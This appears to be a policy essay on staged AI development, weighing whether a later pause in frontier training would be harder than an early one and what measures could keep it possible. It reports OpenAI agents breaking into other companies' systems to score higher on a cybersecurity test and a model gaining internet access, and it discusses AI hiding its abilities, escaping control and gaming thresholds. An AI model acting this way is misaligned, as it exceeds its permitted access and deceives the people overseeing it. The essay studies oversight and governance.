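The Chinese government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but later plans did not. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. A month earlier the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Rivalry with the United States is the obvious motive for those controls, but economic interests seem to have narrowed their scope. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict running certain models on computers abroad, but foreign customers could still pay to use them through websites and apps.

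## Staged AI development: would early benefits make a later pause harder?

Staged AI development means building and using AI up to some level, then pausing or imposing strict controls at a later, more dangerous stage. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training or deploying more capable systems. Staged development works only if companies or governments can still stop when the dangerous stage arrives, and by then AI revenue may be far higher than it is now.

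### The case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. If people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it goes well, then launching it now raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. This is because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years.

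Waiting may still be better if safety research is reducing the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best time to launch is when another month of research would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes in that month. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, his formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, when the risk would be 3.4%.

Bostrom then divides the wait in two. The first part is the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is technically ready. The second is any delay people choose before deploying it widely. During the first part, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it in confinement, adjust it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after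 that. The best pause therefore comes just after AGI is ready and usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also better to reach AGI sooner, because the period of fast safety progress then starts earlier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, and that slowing down for a year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

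Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose safety research may become more productive as its AI improves. That favours delaying the research, but the earlier systems stay as dangerous as they were in the meantime, and a late pause can't undo anything that went wrong before it began.

Bostrom's figures also depend on counting only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this ignores future generations, and that Bostrom doesn't address whether people would consent to the gamble. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should accept a longer wait.

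A staged plan depends more on the assumption that leaders will be free to choose the delay. Bostrom thinks the time until AGI is hard to change, partly because competition drives investment, but that the pause afterwards may, in some scenarios, be a deliberate choice. He doesn't explain why competition would weaken just as a company acquired an extremely valuable product. He says that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and that the leading developer is now only months ahead. But his models don't account for that willingness falling as the industry grows. If the pause never came, hurrying towards AGI would have cut short the early safety research without gaining the productive period that was supposed to replace it.

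### Would stopping be harder or easier later?

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that the point at which a pause would most help safety research may also be when it is hardest to achieve politically. By human level he means AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such a system would be so valuable that companies would be desperate to continue and would lobby against any attempt to stop them. A developer that had planned to use its lead for safety work would have to accept a certain loss to avoid a disaster that might not happen. Dickens doubts that anyone in that position could weigh the risk rationally.

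He also expects a late pause to be harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage can do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will have trouble finding violators. AI that could replace most workers might also change society so much that a plan made beforehand no longer fits.

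Dickens was adding to the AI researcher Katja Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible. Grace argues that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. Officials would learn to monitor training and negotiate with other countries, and voters who dislike AI but think it unstoppable would see that governments can stop it. People who prefer to wait often assume that the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, so a pause now would use up support that will matter more later. But organising a halt would take time, so anyone who waited for the last safe moment would probably miss it.

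Bostrom suggests that pausing too early could also make it harder to pause later, when a pause would be useful, because people may decide that the first one was pointless.

Leaded petrol offers some support for Bostrom's view, since almost half a century passed between the suspension of sales in 1925 and the first national rule. But the government set up no lasting oversight during that suspension and left later research to the industry. The American ban on CFC spray cans in 1978 did more to help later regulation, because it left DuPont with less to lose from wider limits in 1986, although the company had fought them for several years. An early pause seems more likely to help a later one if it leaves behind inspectors, data or companies with less to lose.

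Dickens gives a good reason to think a late pause might be easier. The public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts taking people's jobs. He hopes this anger will outweigh the profits. In the 1970s, layoffs helped American carmakers win delays in regulation because the workers needed the industry to recover. Workers who lose their jobs to AI don't have that reason to protect the AI industry, so unemployment could strengthen the will to regulate it.

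It is less clear whether job losses would lead to a pause, because stopping work on stronger models wouldn't bring back jobs that existing models already do. People who had lost their jobs might reasonably ask for income support, or for limits on how employers use AI, before asking for a halt to training. The votes against data centres in the 2026 midterms similarly expressed anger at the industry without regulating its models.

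### What a halt would cost, and whom

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the influence of AI companies as reversible.

Barnett does not explain these two ratings, but there is a plausible reason for them. Companies can lose their influence within a few years through an election, a scandal or a split in the industry, as General Motors found in 1966. Dependence is spread over many separate arrangements, such as staff a firm no longer employs, skills people have stopped learning and military systems designed around AI, and no single vote can undo them all. However, cigarette companies kept much of their influence for decades after 1964, so "reversible" may be an optimistic rating for company influence.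 Barnett also thinks that company influence makes dependence a bigger obstacle, and that both make states less likely to accept international inspection.

Barnett would stop the training of stronger models but leave existing ones running, to limit the losses from a pause. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. A programmer, for example, would keep the same coding assistant and lose only the improvements a newer one would have brought.

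Users might even benefit from a pause at first. In Gan's scenario, a leading laboratory uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If it stopped developing stronger models and gave customers all the freed computing power, they would have more than twice as much as before. If it used that power for safety research instead, customers would notice little change.

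Investors would lose much more, because they have paid for progress that hasn't happened yet. Barnett notes that people funding large projects, such as the current data centre buildout, assume that capabilities will keep improving. Companies could still find new customers for existing models during a halt, so some of the investment would pay off, but the share prices of AI companies would probably fall sharply. A government that halted training would therefore have to resist investors more than users. Resisting investors may be no easier, given how fast shares fell after the midterms over the mere possibility of new rules.

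This way of limiting the losses from a pause works only while the existing models are safe enough to leave running. If one were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, might fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's plan, in which the best time to pause is after the dangerous system exists. Safety researchers could then study the real system, but someone could also steal it.

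Waiting also makes training harder to control. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 of the same chips in four years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the higher rate.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was a staged plan for one company. In it, Anthropic defined rising levels of danger and promised to stop training stronger models if it lacked the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

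Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors that month, and a company that might have to stop work on its next product is a riskier investment. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a rival that overtook Anthropic would take customers as well as the technical lead. One test is whether a company would accept a restriction that applied to every company. If competition is its only reason not to pause, it should welcome one, as Phil Myers thought carmakers should in 1970.

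Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, provided that the leading laboratories take part and can show that they have slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing down together.

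But Amodei's objections to a pause go beyond competition between companies. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also thinks companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Competition probably best explains dropping the promise, but a binding rule for all American companies would not by itself remove his other reasons for continuing.

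The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's goals match what its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off work on advancing its models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he describes six weeks as very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

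The six-week delay probably matters much less for safety than for the race between companies. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low mainly because other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use better methods when it starts training.

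Anthropic's other new promise may have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

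These steps show that a successful company can hold back a little under commercial pressure, even while its rivals continue. But they cost Anthropic little revenue in the short run, because its current models stayed on sale. A delay long enough for a rival to take Anthropic's place would test the company's restraint much more.

OpenAI's pauses were more clearly a response to security incidents. In July 2026, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, its AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It then stopped training and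 testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI stopped despite commercial pressure and competition. It had lost control of its own systems, and another breach could have brought lawsuits and new rules as well as damage. Competition may help explain why the pauses were so short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. So far companies have chosen when and why to pause, and have done so for days or weeks, whereas Bostrom's plan may require them to hold back a finished product for years.

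### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Governments have much less time to respond to AI than they had with earlier technologies. American cigarette consumption took more than sixty years to peak, and leaded petrol took about a quarter of a century to become nearly universal. AI gained more than a billion users within four years of ChatGPT's release. The American ban on CFC sprays, one of the quickest responses among the earlier cases, came four years after the first scientific warning. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan uses, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with half of the gain in the last three months. If that is roughly right, a government that started responding when AI automated software engineering, and took as long as the CFC ban did, would act more than two years after AI had overtaken the top experts.

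Mistakes may also be harder to correct with AI than with lead or tobacco. Blood lead levels fell when governments took lead out of petrol, and many smokers quit. Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison because it stays in the air for centuries, but each year's emissions add only a little to the damage. A dangerous model that people have copied could do harm long after a ban, and an AI system that escaped human control might prevent anyone from imposing one. The worst harms from AI would be neither gradual nor reversible, so they would fail Parson's test for whether regulation can catch up late.

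The availability of substitutes is the most encouraging part of the comparison. If governments halted training, existing models would be a good substitute for the next ones for most users, much as unleaded petrol was for leaded, and would cost nothing more to develop. They would be less satisfactory for an army that needs an advantage over its enemy, or for a patient waiting for a cure that only stronger AI might find.

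Evidence of harm could make a later pause easier or harder. The damage from cigarettes and leaded petrol took decades to establish, while OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in plain view before doing much damage. Incidents like that could help regulation, as the General Motors scandal did in 1966. However, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its intentions and abilities. Visible failures might therefore stop while the danger remained, and a government waiting for a clear warning might take their absence as a sign of safety.

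Rivalry between states is a bigger obstacle to pausing AI than it was to regulating most of the earlier technologies. A country that bans cigarettes is no worse off if its neighbours keep smoking, but one that stops developing AI is exposed to whatever other countries build. Ozone and climate policy had a similar problem, and governments solved it for ozone because there were few producers and they could agree on terms. Few countries lead in AI, which should help too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because the follower gets much of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That would give the leader some time to negotiate, but not the years that Bostrom's longer pauses would take.

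### Measures that could keep a later pause possible

A legislature could decide in advance what would trigger a pause, such as an AI that can carry out AI research without human help. As with Callander's early agency, opponents would then need a new law to stop it. Such commitments have a mixed record. Congress postponed its limits on car exhaust, and two presidents declined to enforce the TikTok law on time. But carmakers still removed most of two pollutants, so even a trigger that is delayed may achieve more than having no trigger.

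A good trigger is harder to write for AI than for exhaust fumes, which a machine can measure. Barnett admits that tests often miss important capabilities and that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Companies could also train models to stay just below whatever threshold the law set.

A legislature could instead set a limit on risk, but someone would have to estimate the risk and how fast research can reduce it. In Gan's scenario of a monthly risk ceiling, the final model starts out at 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. At 2.9 months per halving, this takes about 17 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, but the scenario allows only 12 months of delay before a rival might catch up. The laboratory can meet both limits by doing some of the safety work during development. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive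 as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits, and politicians would have to give up one of them.

Amodei proposes a simpler rule that would not require proof of danger. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock calculate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining that much time would therefore depend largely on the agency's willingness to lengthen the wait.

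Any of these rules would be easier to enforce if governments tracked chips. A few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in large data centres, so governments could start now at fairly low cost. Barnett suggests building tamper-resistant location checks into new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports a Chip Security bill in Congress.

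If chips were tracked, smugglers and armies would still have reasons to hide them, and better training methods would gradually make small, hidden groups of chips more dangerous. Bostrom also fears that the controls needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. That objection applies more strongly to searching every small computer than to recording the location of a few million specialised chips. Tracking would weaken the argument that a pause is pointless because others would cheat, though it would not create the political will for one.

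An international pause would need especially good monitoring, and for longer. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a staged plan in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan's model casts doubt on whether the pause could last five years. In the model, both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so the time a cheating country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The other country therefore has to watch more and more closely. In the main example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures rest on assumptions that nobody can check, but they suggest that cheap, reliable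 monitoring needs to exist before the pause starts. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that domestic regulation may have to come first.

Somebody also has to notice when the dangerous stage has arrived. That is another reason to create an agency early, besides Callander's point that a powerful industry would find an early agency harder to stop. The agency could hire experts before it needed them and require companies to report incidents and new capabilities. It could also place independent evaluators inside companies with much the same access as employees, as Amodei recommends.

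The agency might never end a pause, a danger raised less often than industry capture or a hostile president disabling the agency. Officials get blamed for allowing a disaster but rarely for delaying a cure. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but might not if a single international body controlled the decision. A pause could therefore be hardest to end under a worldwide agreement, which would also make it easiest to enforce.

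A pause on AI development could realistically last longer than the evidence justifies, as Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops shows. European governments still keep farmers from growing nearly all of these crops, despite the lack of good evidence that eating approved ones does harm. A law that lets an agency pause AI development could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish, at the start of a pause, what evidence would let development resume.
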